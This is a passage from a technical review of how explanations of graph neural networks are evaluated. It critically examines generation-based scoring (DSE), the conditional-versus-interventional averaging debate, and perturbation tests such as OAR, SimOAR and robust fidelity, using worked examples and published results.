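A generation-based test completes the explanatory subgraph into many different full graphs, known as surrogate graphs, using a generative model that has learned from the training data what full graphs look like. The evaluator then averages the GNN's output over these surrogates:

$$\text{score}(G_S) = \mathbb{E}_{G^* \sim p(G^* \mid G_S)}\left[f(G^*)_c\right]$$

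Here $G^*$ is a surrogate graph that contains the explanation $G_S$, $p(G^* \mid G_S)$ is the distribution of full graphs given $G_S$, and $c$ is the class the GNN predicted for the original graph.

In the worked example for fidelity, the model gave "house" a probability of 0.95 on the full graph and 0.40 on the explanation alone. Suppose a generator attaches five different trees to the same explanation, and the model gives "house" probabilities of 0.96, 0.93, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.96 on the resulting graphs. The average is 0.94, so the explanation contained nearly all the evidence, and the fall to 0.40 came from testing it without a surrounding graph. If the average were 0.45, the explanation would be missing some of the evidence.

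A partial explanation gets an intermediate score. In BA-2Motifs, a three-edge path can occur in graphs of either class, so an ideal generator would complete it into a house graph about half the time. If the model assigns "house" a probability of 0.95 on house graphs and 0.05 on cycle graphs, the path scores about 0.5.

The same method can replace Fid+, by completing what remains after the evaluator deletes the explanation. On TR3, deleting the motif leaves a bare tree. Every training graph has a motif, so an ideal generator would add a house, a cycle or a crane, each about a third of the time. Wu and colleagues outline this version, but in their experiments they complete only the explanation.

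### The causal diagram behind DSE

Their method, Deconfounded Subgraph Evaluation (DSE), is derived from a causal diagram. The full graph $G$ and a distribution shift $D$ both influence which subgraph $G_S$ the explainer returns. $G_S$ influences the model's output $Y$, and so does $D$, because a shifted input can produce an arbitrary output. $D$ is therefore a confounder, a common cause of $G_S$ and $Y$ that would create an association between them even if $G_S$ had no effect on $Y$. A removal-based test measures the total association between $G_S$ and $Y$, but the evaluator wants only the part that $G_S$ causes.

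Researchers usually handle a confounder by comparing cases where it has the same value, but nobody can measure $D$. Front-door adjustment avoids measuring it by using an intermediate variable. In the textbook example, an unmeasured trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. If smoking causes cancer only through tar in the lungs, and the trait doesn't affect tar directly, a researcher can estimate how much smoking increases tar and how much tar increases cancer risk among people with the same smoking habits. Combining these estimates gives the effect of smoking on cancer risk.

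In DSE, the surrogate graph $G^*$ takes the place of tar:

$$P(Y \mid do(G_S = g)) = \sum_{g^*} P(G^* = g^* \mid G_S = g) \sum_{g'} P(Y \mid G^* = g^*, G_S = g')\, P(G_S = g')$$

The left side is the distribution of the output if the evaluator sets the fragment to $g$ by hand, which $do$ denotes. On the right, $g^*$ runs over the possible completions of $g$, each weighted by its probability. For each completion, the inner sum averages the output over all fragments $g'$ that could have occurred, weighted by how common they are. This average is meant to remove the influence of $D$.

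### The generator

DSE generates surrogates with a conditional variational graph auto-encoder (CVGAE). Its encoder compresses the input into vectors, and its decoder builds a graph from them. "Variational" means the encoder outputs a distribution for each vector, so repeated samples give different graphs.

The encoder represents each node $i$ as a random vector $z_i$ with two halves. It computes the mean and spread of one half from the full graph, and the mean and spread of the other half from the fragment. The decoder is a small network that takes the vectors of two nodes and outputs the probability of an edge between them. It can therefore add edges that the original graph didn't have.

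During training, the algorithm deletes random parts of real graphs, and the generator learns to restore them. Its objective has three parts. The first rewards accurate reconstruction of the deleted edges, with a small penalty that pulls the node vectors towards a standard normal distribution. The second is a contrastive loss, which makes graphs of the same class have similar representations:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\mathbb{E}_G\left[\log \frac{\sum_{G' \in B_+} \exp(s(z_G, z_{G'})/\tau)}{\sum_{G'' \in B_+ \cup B_-} \exp(s(z_G, z_{G''})/\tau)}\right]$$

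The vector $z_G$ summarises all the node vectors of graph $G$, and $s$ is the inner product of two such vectors. $B_+$ holds graphs of the same class as $G$, $B_-$ holds graphs of other classes, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates them. The loss is small when $G$ resembles only graphs of its own class.

The third part is adversarial. A second network, the discriminator, receives a graph and a class label and learns to score real graphs above generated ones, while the generator learns to raise the scores of its own graphs. Because the score depends on the label, the generator does best when its graphs look like real graphs of that class.

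To score an explanation, the evaluator freezes the generator and samples surrogates. Wu and colleagues drew 50 surrogates for the explanation "weak" and "n't funny", and the explanation's score rose from 0.385 to 0.913.

The random deletions in training may not prepare the generator for real explanations. The masking ratio was 0.3 on TR3 and 0.6 on the other two datasets. If this is the share of edges deleted, the generator was trained on fragments that kept 70% or 40% of the graph, but had to complete explanations that kept only 15% or 20%. Those explanations would be out-of-distribution for the generator, much as bare fragments are for the GNN.

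### Whether the causal assumptions hold

Front-door adjustment requires that the fragment affects the output only through the surrogate, which is true here because the surrogate is the GNN's only input. It also requires that no common cause links the fragment to the surrogate, or the surrogate to the output, except through the fragment. The diagram meets this condition because it has no arrow from $D$ to $G^*$. But Wu and colleagues define $D$ to include the training data and the weights the GNN learned from them. The generator also learns from the training data, so the diagram should have an arrow from $D$ to $G^*$. It should also have one from the full graph $G$ to $G^*$, because the encoder processes $G$.

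The confounding argument has a more basic problem. A trained GNN is a fixed function, so its output on the surrogate $g^*$ doesn't depend on which fragment $g'$ the surrogate came from. The term $P(Y \mid G^* = g^*, G_S = g')$ is then the same for every $g'$, and the inner sum reduces to the GNN's output on $g^*$. This leaves the simple average from the start of this section. The correction for $D$ has no effect, and the whole benefit comes from giving the GNN more realistic graphs.

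FIDO, an earlier method for images, averages a classifier's output over filled-in pictures. For a fixed classifier, this gives the same result as the formula with the second adjustment, which also weakens Wu and colleagues' claim that FIDO's average is biased without it.

### What the encoder sees

A surrogate should depend on the original graph only through the fragment. Suppose an explainer returns two irrelevant tree edges from a house graph in TR3. An ideal generator would add a house only about a third of the time, so the explanation would score about 0.33. But if the encoder also receives the full graph, it can encode the fact that there was a house. The decoder then restores the house, and the two irrelevant edges get a high score.

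In DSE, the encoder's formula and the training algorithm both include the full graph. Neither the main text nor the appendices specify what the encoder receives during scoring, and both obvious options have problems. If it receives the full graph, it can pass the missing part to the decoder, which is supposed to generate that part itself. If the evaluator replaces the encoder's half of each vector with random noise, the decoder gets vectors unlike those it was trained on. The penalty meant to make the vectors resemble noise had a weight of only 0.0001.

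The published scores rule out a complete leak on two of the datasets. If the generator always restored the original graph, every explanation would score close to the full graph, at about 0.96 on TR3 and 0.98 on the superpixel digits, but the actual scores are far lower.

On the movie reviews (the Graph-SST2 dataset), a leak is harder to rule out, because all six explainers scored between 95.2% and 96.4%. The text and the formulas are also inconsistent about which nodes a surrogate contains. Wu and colleagues describe it as a limitation that the generator can only add edges between nodes of the explanation. A house could then gain at most four edges and no tree. But the decoder's formula covers every node in the original graph. If surrogates keep all the nodes, they also keep every word of the review, so the GNN could predict the sentiment from words that the explanation left out.

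An evaluator can check for leaks by scoring an empty explanation, which contains no information about the graph. Its average score should match the share of each class in the data, about one third on TR3 and one tenth on the digits. A higher score means the surrogates contain information from somewhere other than the explanation.

### How DSE ranked six explainers

Wu and colleagues compared DSE's rankings with the same references as for the removal-based test, which were precision on TR3 and the digits and the volunteers' choices on the movie reviews. DSE's Spearman rank correlation with these references was 0.943 on TR3, 0.943 on the digits and 0.714 on the reviews, compared with 0.011, −0.142 and 0.657 for the removal-based test.

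| Explainer | TR3: DSE score | TR3: precision | Digits: DSE score | Digits: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 43.23% | 86.5% | 10.98% | 33.0% |
| GradCAM | 43.18% | 75.1% | 11.51% | 31.4% |
| GNNExplainer | 41.73% | 56.3% | 12.27% | 57.8% |
| Causal Screening | 40.31% | 66.5% | 10.96% | 19.5% |
| PGMExplainer | 39.58% | 48.5% | 10.77% | 2.3% |
| CXPlain | 38.61% | 34.4% | 10.78% | 11.1% |

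On each dataset, DSE's ranking of the six explainers differs from the reference ranking by one swap of adjacent explainers. A random ordering would match the reference at least this closely less than 1% of the time, so the agreement is probably not luck. GNNExplainer ranked fourth on the digits when the GNN saw bare explanations, but it ranks first under DSE, in line with its precision.

The best explainer scores only 12.3%, while guessing among the ten digits would give 10%. The scores of CXPlain and PGMExplainer differ by 0.01 percentage points, although one has nearly five times the precision of the other. The table of results gives no margins of error, so readers can't tell which of these differences would remain if the generator were run again. The scores may be low partly because the explanations are small, and a few edges of a motif can fit several classes.

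The improvement on the reviews, from 0.657 to 0.714, is slight, because swapping two adjacent items in a ranking of six can change the correlation by that much. DSE also did much worse in a later comparison by Fang and colleagues.

Judging single explanations is harder than ranking explainers by their averages. For each explainer, Wu and colleagues correlated the scores of its explanations with their precision. With bare explanations, the correlations were mostly negative. DSE raised them, most notably for GNNExplainer on the digits, from −0.11 to 0.17. But a correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation, and for some explainers the correlation was still negative. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the limits of their generator. A user would therefore learn little from the DSE score of a single explanation.

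### How realistic the surrogates are

A complete ground-truth subgraph contains everything needed to identify the class, so the GNN should classify realistic surrogates almost as well as the original graphs. The table shows how far the generator's surrogates fall short of this. For TR3 and the digits, the table gives the GNN's score for the correct class when the generator completes the ground truth. For the reviews, which have no ground truth, it gives the log-likelihood of completed random subgraphs under a statistical model of the training graphs.

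| Graph given to the model | TR3 | Digits | Reviews (log-likelihood) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment alone | 0.438 | 0.408 | 24.0 |
| Completed at random | 0.451 | 0.448 | 38.8 |
| Completed by a standard graph auto-encoder | 0.469 | 0.205 | 37.6 |
| Completed by CVGAE | 0.603 | 0.552 | 45.8 |
| Original full graph | 0.958 | 0.982 | 35.3 |

CVGAE is clearly the best of these generators on the first two datasets, but it closes only 32% of the gap between fragment and full graph on TR3 and 25% on the digits. Even a perfect explanation would therefore lose about 0.36 on TR3 because of the generator. On the reviews, CVGAE's graphs are more likely under the statistical model than real graphs are. Wu and colleagues count a higher likelihood as better, but CVGAE's graphs are further from the real graphs than random completions are. Wu and colleagues also note that some of CVGAE's completed reviews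 are ungrammatical.

The other measure of quality is the squared difference between the GNN's output on the original graph and its average output on the surrogates. CVGAE lowers this from 0.794 for random completion to 0.598 on TR3, from 1.325 to 0.910 on the digits, and from 0.060 to 0.057 on the reviews.

Both measures can reward leaks. A generator that copied the original graph would bring the squared difference to zero, and one that added a house to every fragment labelled "house" would score very well on the first measure. In Wu and colleagues' ablation study, removing the contrastive loss, which uses class labels, cut CVGAE's gain over bare fragments from 0.165 to 0.068 on TR3 and from 0.144 to 0.038 on the digits. Much of CVGAE's advantage therefore depends on class information. That information may simply help it learn what each class looks like, but these measures can't distinguish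 that from leaking the answer.

### Chlorine and the amino group

Even a generator given only the fragment can make the wrong part of a graph look important. In the Mutagenicity dataset, according to Fang and colleagues, molecules with chlorine always also have an amino group (NH₂). The amino group, not the chlorine, makes a molecule mutagenic.

Suppose a GNN has learned this correctly. It gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.90 if a molecule has an amino group and 0.10 otherwise, and it ignores chlorine. An explainer wrongly returns a carbon–chlorine bond. The generator has learned that chlorine and amino groups occur together, so it adds an amino group to, say, 80% of the surrogates. The explanation then scores

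$$0.8 \times 0.90 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.74$$

although chlorine never affects the GNN's output. If the generator adds the amino group every time, the score rises to 0.90, the same as for the correct explanation.

Fang and colleagues present this case as an illustration, and it isn't an argument for going back to removal. In their example, the GNN also predicts "mutagenic" when given only the carbon–chlorine bond, because a bare bond is so unlike a real molecule. The removal-based test therefore overrates the explanation too, though for a different reason than the generation-based test.

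A generator that reproduces the data more accurately would not help, because it would add the amino group more reliably. Averaging separately over surrogates with and without an amino group may help. In the 80% case, the averages would be 0.90 with the group and 0.10 without it, which shows that the amino group is responsible. But if every surrogate has one, there is nothing to compare, and the evaluator has to hand-build molecules with chlorine and no amino group.

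### Fidelity to the data or to the model

Researchers who explain predictions on tabular data have argued about this problem for years. To estimate what a model would output given only some of the features, they have two main ways to fill in the rest. Conditional averaging draws the missing values from cases that match the known ones, as DSE does with graphs. Interventional averaging draws them from the whole dataset, regardless of the known values.

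Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give a minimal example. Two features are always equal, each being 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model outputs the first feature and ignores the second, which corresponds to the chlorine. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Shapley values with conditional averaging credit each feature with 0.25, because knowing either one reveals the output. With interventional averaging, the first feature gets 0.5 and the second gets nothing. Janzing and colleagues conclude that interventional averaging is right, since it measures the effect of changing the model's inputs.

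Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) argue for conditional averaging instead in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*. Interventional averaging creates combinations that never occur, such as a digit with pixels pasted in from other digits, and the model's output on them is unreliable. In a synthetic outlier-detection task with known correct explanations, interventional explanations were wrong at least a quarter of the time, and up to two-thirds with more noise. Conditional explanations were wrong far less often.

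They also show how interventional averaging can hide a model's dependence on a feature. They took a network that predicts income and trained it further to ignore sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, presumably by using correlated features. The interventional importance of sex fell to zero, while the conditional importance stayed about the same.

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice between interventional and conditional averaging depends on the purpose. For applicants denied a loan, changing the features with the highest interventional importance lowered the predicted risk of default much more than changing those with the highest conditional importance. Conditional importance was better at finding the 40 genes, among 1,000 candidates, that determined a simulated drug response. The paper recommends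 interventional averaging for most explainable AI, where the goal is to explain the model itself. The dispute continues, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists both positions and describes this as often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution.

#### What this means for graphs

DSE is true to the data under this division. Frye and colleagues prove that conditional averaging gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on all realistic inputs. For an ideal model, the score of a set of features is the probability of the label given those features, which doesn't depend on the model's inner workings.

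On BA-2Motifs, therefore, DSE with a perfect generator couldn't distinguish a GNN that detects houses from one that counts edges. If the explanation is the house, every 25-node surrogate has 26 edges, so the edge-counting GNN predicts "house" each time and the explanation gets a perfect score. Six random edges from the tree would score only about 0.5, because half of their surrogates would be cycle graphs. The test would rank the house far above the random edges, even though this GNN counts every edge equally.

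It also limits what the correlations of 0.943 can show. With an accurate GNN and a good generator, a DSE score is close to the probability of the label given the explanation. In TR3, the motif determines the label, so explanations that contain more of the motif will generally score higher whatever rule the GNN follows. The correlations are therefore evidence that the surrogates are realistic enough to carry information about the class, but only weak evidence that DSE measures the GNN's decision process.

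### Avoiding the leak

Frye and colleagues designed their generator to fill in missing features without receiving them. One encoder processes complete inputs, and a second, masked encoder learns to produce matching vectors from partial inputs. Only the masked encoder runs during evaluation. A graph generator with the same design would remove the doubt about what DSE's encoder receives.

Another method needs no generator. It trains a new network, the surrogate model, to predict the original model's output on the complete input from only part of that input. With enough training, the surrogate's prediction approaches the conditional average. On handwritten digits, its mean squared error was 0.0121, compared with 0.0257 for the generator and 0.0448 for interventional averaging. It also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations. But the evaluator must train a new surrogate for each model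 to be explained, while one generator works for all models trained on the same data.

### Sharing a generator between explainer and test

A generation-based test may favour an explainer that uses the same generator to find its explanations. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018) faced this problem in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation* with FIDO, which searches for a small region of an image that preserves the classifier's prediction when a generator fills in the rest.

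To compare FIDO with other methods, Chang and colleagues deleted pixels in order of importance and filled each gap with their strongest generator. They counted how many pixels it took to lower the classifier's confidence by a given amount, across 1,533 images. The version of FIDO that used the same generator needed the fewest. They acknowledge that this version may have had an advantage, but versions with two other generators also beat the methods that fill gaps with blur or random colours. A fair test of graph explainers should include a generator that none of them uses.

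### Later generators

Most later work on graphs uses generators to find explanations rather than to score them. In *Generating In-Distribution Proxy Graphs for Explaining Graph Neural Networks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduce ProxyExplainer, which trains an explainer with nearly the same average as DSE. One auto-encoder reconstructs the explanation and another produces a varied version of the complement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues evaluate the explainer by AUROC against ground truth.

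ProxyExplainer's generator would make a poor test because it starts from the actual complement. If the explanation consists of two irrelevant edges, the complement still contains the house, and a slightly altered copy probably would too. The GNN would then predict "house", so the irrelevant edges would score well.

An earlier explainer, MixupExplainer, combines the explanation with the complement of a different graph, which is close to interventional averaging. A carbon–chlorine bond joined to parts of random molecules would come with an amino group only as often as molecules in general have one, so it would get little undeserved credit. However, the method produces unusual combinations, and Chen, Zhang and colleagues object that it treats an explanation and its surroundings as independent, which they rarely are.

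Diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise, are now standard for generating images. Fang and colleagues left their use in evaluation to future work, and GNN research has mainly used them to produce explanations. *Discrete Diffusion-Based Model-Level Explanation of Heterogeneous GNNs with Node Features* (2025) uses one to generate a typical graph for each class, which explains the model as a whole rather than a single prediction. It also compares the structure and node features of the generated graphs with those of the training data, a check that would also be useful for DSE's surrogates.

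Recent evaluation methods tend to avoid generators. *AIMing for Standardised Explainability Evaluation in GNNs* (2026) uses random edits to the graph to reduce the OOD problem, and Di Mauro and colleagues list randomised removal, fine-tuning and retraining as ways to address it. Speed may be one reason. In timings by Fang and colleagues, DSE took about 2 milliseconds per graph, 14 to 16 times as long as a removal-based test. That is still fast enough for most uses, so the difficulty of training and checking a generator is probably the larger obstacle.

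## Tests that disturb only part of the graph: robust fidelity and OAR

A removal-based test deletes the whole explanation or everything outside it, and a generation-based test replaces what it deletes with something new. A third approach changes only a few edges, so the test graph stays close to the original. One such graph reveals little, so the evaluator generates many at random, runs the GNN on each and averages the outputs. If the changes leave the explanation intact and the average stays near the original output, the evaluator concludes that the explanation contains most of what the model uses.

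### OAR: from an attack to an average

Fang and colleagues start from adversarial robustness, which measures how much an attacker must change an input to make a model err. In their test, OOD-resistant Adversarial Robustness (OAR), the attacker has to leave the explanation alone. The robustness of an explanation is the smallest change elsewhere that flips the prediction:

$$\delta(G_S) = \min_{A'} \sum_{u \neq v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \quad \text{such that} \quad \arg\max_k f(G')_k \neq c \quad \text{and} \quad A'_{uv} = A_{uv} \text{ for all } u, v \in V_S$$

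Here $A$ is the adjacency matrix, where $A_{uv}$ is 1 if an edge joins nodes $u$ and $v$ and 0 otherwise. $A'$ is the adjacency matrix of the changed graph $G'$, $V_S$ is the set of nodes in the explanation, and $c$ is the predicted class. A good explanation has a high $\delta$, because an attacker who can't change the important edges has to change many unimportant ones.

This definition is hard to use. If the explanation contains everything that matters, there may be no change to the complement that flips the prediction, and then the minimum doesn't exist. Where it does exist, finding it is difficult, and practical attack algorithms settle for approximate answers that could favour some explainers over others. Fang and colleagues therefore turn the question around. They change the complement at random and measure the average effect on the output:

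$$\delta^*(G_S) = \mathbb{E}_{G'}\left[f(G')_c - f(G)_c\right]$$

A value near zero is good. *Explainable Graph Neural Networks Under Fire* (2024) points out that this step replaces the adversarial attack with random perturbation. Despite its name, OAR measures the average effect of random changes, not the worst.

The 26-edge house graph can illustrate an advantage of the replacement. The model again gives "house" a probability of 0.95 if the house is complete and 0.05 otherwise. The table compares three six-edge explanations when the test deletes one, three or five of the other 20 edges.

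| Explanation | Fewest deletions that flip the prediction | Average output, 1 deletion | 3 deletions | 5 deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The house | none exists | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Five house edges and one tree edge | 1 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| Six tree edges | 1 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The size of the smallest attack doesn't distinguish a nearly complete explanation from a worthless one, because a single deletion defeats both. The average separates them, but the gap between their scores depends on how many edges the evaluator deletes.

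The table assumes that the test may delete any edge the explainer didn't return. The formula is more lenient because it protects every pair of nodes in the explanation, even if the explainer didn't return the edge between them. Five house edges touch all five house nodes, so the sixth edge would be protected and the second explanation would score 0.95. Three edges can be enough to touch all five nodes, and an explanation made of those three would get a perfect score with a recall of 0.5. The published algorithm requires only that the explanation stay fixed, so anyone implementing the test has to decide which edges that includes.

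### Weighting by reconstruction error

Even one deleted edge can produce an unrealistic graph, such as a molecule with a broken ring. OAR gives such graphs less weight. Before the evaluation, a variational graph auto-encoder (VGAE), a simpler relative of DSE's generator, learns to encode and reconstruct the graphs in the dataset. It estimates the probability of an edge between $u$ and $v$ as $\sigma(z_u^\top z_v)$, where $z_u$ and $z_v$ are the two nodes' vectors and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The reconstruction loss of a changed graph is

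$$L(G') = -\log p(A' \mid Z)$$

where $Z$ holds all the node vectors. Graphs unlike the training data should be harder to reconstruct and so have a higher loss. The full procedure deletes a share $R$ of the graph's edges, always from outside the explanation, and repeats this $N$ times. The score is a weighted average of the outputs:

$$\text{OAR}(G_S) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, f(G'_i)_c, \qquad w_i = \frac{1/L(G'_i)}{\sum_j 1/L(G'_j)}$$

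The definitions allow the test to add edges as well, but the algorithm only deletes them.

Suppose three changed graphs have losses of 100, 110 and 200, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20. The weights are 0.42, 0.38 and 0.21, so the score is 0.79, compared with a plain average of 0.70. The third graph still counts half as much as the first, even if it is a molecule that couldn't exist.

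Reconstruction loss is only a rough measure of realism. The encoder receives the changed graph, so a graph that is easy to compress and recover can have a low loss even if it is unlikely in the data. The loss also covers only the edges, not the node features. In the examples Fang and colleagues show, the weights fall when a deletion breaks a carbon ring, but a few examples can't establish how often the weights are wrong.

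### SimOAR and running times

SimOAR, the simplified version, drops the auto-encoder. It keeps the share $R$ small and takes the plain average:

$$\text{SimOAR}(G_S) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(G'_i)_c$$

Fang and colleagues justify this by observing that graphs with the same number of deletions tend to have similar losses, so their weights would be similar. If so, OAR and SimOAR should give nearly the same scores, but the published scores are often far apart. For PGExplainer on the superpixel digits, OAR gives 63.9% and SimOAR 33.3%; for the gradient method on Mutagenicity, OAR gives 52.1% and SimOAR 75.5%. Either the weights vary more than Fang and colleagues suggest, or the two tests deleted different shares of the edges. The paper doesn't state the value of $R$ used in its experiments.

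The times below are in milliseconds per graph.

| Test | BA3 | TR3 | Digits | Mutagenicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal-based | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| OAR | 1.16 | 1.32 | 1.77 | 1.78 |
| SimOAR | 0.84 | 0.65 | 1.03 | 0.96 |

SimOAR takes about seven times as long as a removal-based test. In the table, OAR takes 1.7 times as long as SimOAR, but the figures for OAR appear to leave out the training of the auto-encoder, which Fang and colleagues put at 93.7% of OAR's running time on the digits. With training included, OAR would take about 16 times as long there as it does without it.

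They recommend SimOAR for most uses. It is faster than OAR and does not rely on a second opaque network to judge explanations of the first. They report that its agreement with recall is only slightly lower than OAR's.

### Robust fidelity and its two sampling rates

OAR and SimOAR change only the complement, so they test whether an explanation is sufficient but not whether it is necessary. Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, modify both of the usual fidelity scores. Let $S_\alpha(H)$ be a random sample of the edges of $H$, which includes each edge independently with probability $\alpha$. The new scores are

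$$\text{Fid}^+_{\alpha_1} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(G)_y - f(G \setminus S_{\alpha_1}(G_S))_y\right], \qquad \text{Fid}^-_{\alpha_2} = \mathbb{E}\left[f(G)_y - f(G_S \cup S_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus G_S))_y\right]$$

where $y$ is the graph's label. The first rate, $\alpha_1$, is the share of the explanation that the test deletes, while $\alpha_2$ is the share of the complement that it keeps. With $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$, these are the ordinary fidelity scores. With $\alpha_1 = 0$ and $\alpha_2 = 1$, the graph never changes and both scores are zero for every explanation. Zheng and colleagues use 0.1 and 0.9, so each score involves deleting about a tenth of one part of the graph. They average over 50 samples and also report the difference $\text{Fid}_\Delta = \text{Fid}^+_{\alpha_1} - \text{Fid}^-_{\alpha_2}$, for which higher is better.

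For the model that needs a complete house, at least one of the six house edges is missing in $1 - 0.9^6 = 47\%$ of samples. An explanation that returns the house therefore has a robust Fid+ of 0.47 × 0.90 = 0.42 and a robust Fid- of 0. An explanation that returns six tree edges has a robust Fid+ of 0 and a robust Fid- of 0.42. The best possible Fid+ is 0.42, compared with 0.90 in the ordinary version, and it is lower for smaller patterns. For a two-edge pattern such as a nitro group, it would be only 0.17, so scores from datasets with patterns of different sizes aren't comparable.

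The sampling method also matters when explanations are small. *F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by members of the same group, describes robust fidelity as removing exactly $\lfloor \alpha_1 s \rfloor$ of the $s$ edges in the explanation. With six edges and a rate of 0.1, that number rounds down to zero, so every explanation would get a robust Fid+ of 0.

Robust Fid- is almost the same test as SimOAR, but it reports the fall in the output instead of the output itself, and it deletes a different number of edges. SimOAR's budget is a share of the whole graph, while robust Fid-'s is a share of the complement. With a 10% budget and a 20-edge explanation of the 26-edge graph, SimOAR would delete three of the remaining six edges, and robust Fid- would delete 0.6 on average.

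Robust fidelity and OAR have an advantage over a generation-based test when the model has learned a shortcut. If the model only counts edges, both give every six-edge explanation of a house graph the same score, whereas a generation-based test would favour the house.

### The theoretical argument

Zheng and colleagues first define a good explanation without relying on deletion. It should be small, and once we know that a graph contains it, we should learn almost nothing more about the model's output from the rest of the graph. Formally, the conditional mutual information between the output and the graph, given the explanation, should be near zero. They call a score well-behaved if it ranks explanations in the same order as this quantity, which nobody can compute for realistic graphs.

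They then construct a case where ordinary fidelity isn't well-behaved. The model predicts class 1 if a graph contains a cycle through all its nodes and has at least a certain number of edges. Nearly every graph in the data has enough edges. The cycle is the ideal explanation, but by itself it has too few edges, so the model predicts class 0 for it. Its $\text{Fid}_\Delta$ is zero. According to the paper, an explanation made of randomly chosen edges can score higher. But the paper's formulas seem to give zero for that explanation too, because a random half of the edges almost never contains the whole cycle. The two explanations would then tie, which still makes the score a poor guide.

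To show that the robust version does better, they assume that the model becomes less reliable as graphs move away from the training data. If a graph differs by $d$ edges from the nearest typical graph, the model agrees with the best possible classifier with probability

$$\left(\frac{1}{d + 1}\right)^{\delta}$$

where $\delta$ now stands for how quickly reliability falls. With $\delta = 0.5$, the model is right 58% of the time after two deletions and 22% of the time after 20, which is the case for small changes in its simplest form. Under this assumption, and with a distinct motif for each class, they derive a lower bound on the robust $\text{Fid}_\Delta$. The bound rises with the probability $p$ that an explainer returns the motif.

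The result shows that a lower bound on the score rises, which doesn't prove that the score rises. The proof covers only explainers that return either the exact motif or nothing, so it doesn't apply to partial explanations or to ones with extra edges. It also assumes much smaller changes to the graph than the experiments make. The deletion rate in the proof is $k/(2n^2)$ for a graph of $n$ nodes, with $k$ smaller than the number of edges in the smallest motif. In BA-2Motifs, where $n$ is 25 and the smallest motif has five edges, the rate could be at most 0.0032. A six-edge house would then lose an edge in about 2% of samples, compared with 47% at the rate of 0.1.

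### Experiments with degraded explanations

Zheng and colleagues tested the scores on explanations of known quality. They started from the planted or annotated subgraph, deleted a share of its edges and added a share of the edges outside it. They varied each share over 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and generated ten random explanations for each combination. They then correlated each score with edit distance, the number of edges by which an explanation differs from the ground truth. A perfect Fid+ would have a correlation of −1 and a perfect Fid- a correlation of 1.

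| Model and dataset | Fid+, ordinary | Fid+, robust | Fid-, ordinary | Fid-, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | −0.210 | 0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 0.457 | 1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | 0.819 | 1.000 |
| GCN, Mutagenicity | −0.190 | −1.000 | −0.276 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 | −0.229 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 | −1.000 | −0.993 |
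| GIN, BA-2Motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 | 0.905 | 1.000 |
| GIN, Mutagenicity | −1.000 | −1.000 | 0.886 | 1.000 |

The robust scores rank the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases. The ordinary scores rank them reasonably well on BA-2Motifs but are nearly useless on Tree-Cycles.

In the eighth case, GIN on Tree-Grid, all the scores rank the explanations almost exactly backwards. Zheng and colleagues suggest that GIN generalises poorly on this dataset because its designers meant it for graph classification. Their accuracy figures don't support this, since GIN reaches 97% on the test nodes and GCN 94%. The experiment assumes throughout that accurate models use the motifs, but the GIN may instead have learned a rule that doesn't depend on the grid in the expected way. The scores could then be right about the model, and the planted grid would be the wrong reference.

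The near-perfect correlations also come from a favourable design. Zheng and colleagues calculated one correlation for each share of added edges and then averaged them. Each correlation therefore compares explanations that are missing different amounts of the motif but contain the same share of irrelevant edges, so the experiment doesn't test whether the scores penalise irrelevant edges. Zheng and colleagues chose this design because they knew that fidelity ignores the size of an explanation.

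The results also depend on the rates. With GCN on Tree-Cycles, the correlation for robust Fid+ changed from strongly negative to positive once $\alpha_1$ rose above 0.2. The recommended values of 0.1 and 0.9 are the mildest that Zheng and colleagues tried, and they work best on the datasets with ground truth. An evaluator can't check whether they also work best on a dataset without it.

As further evidence, they trained an auto-encoder to map BA-2Motifs graphs to two dimensions. Bare explanations and complements landed far from the original graphs, while graphs with a tenth of the explanation deleted landed among them. Part of this overlap is trivial, because if the sampling treats each edge independently, more than half of the samples delete no edges from the house or cycle and are identical to the original graphs.

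Robust fidelity took between 4 and 17 times as long as ordinary fidelity in these experiments. On BA-2Motifs with GCN, ordinary fidelity took 3 seconds and robust fidelity took 49. The average scores were already stable with 10 samples, so an evaluator could save much of that time by using only 10.

### Large explanations score well

For the model that needs a complete house, returning the entire graph gives the same robust scores as returning only the house. Fid- is 0 because no edges are left outside the explanation to disturb. Each house edge still disappears with probability 0.1, so Fid+ is still 0.42. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't solve this problem.

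Even random explanations get better scores as they grow. For the same model and graph, robust Fid- averages 0.34 for six random edges and 0.12 for 20, because fewer house edges remain outside the larger explanation. As with ordinary fidelity, scores are comparable only between explanations of the same size.

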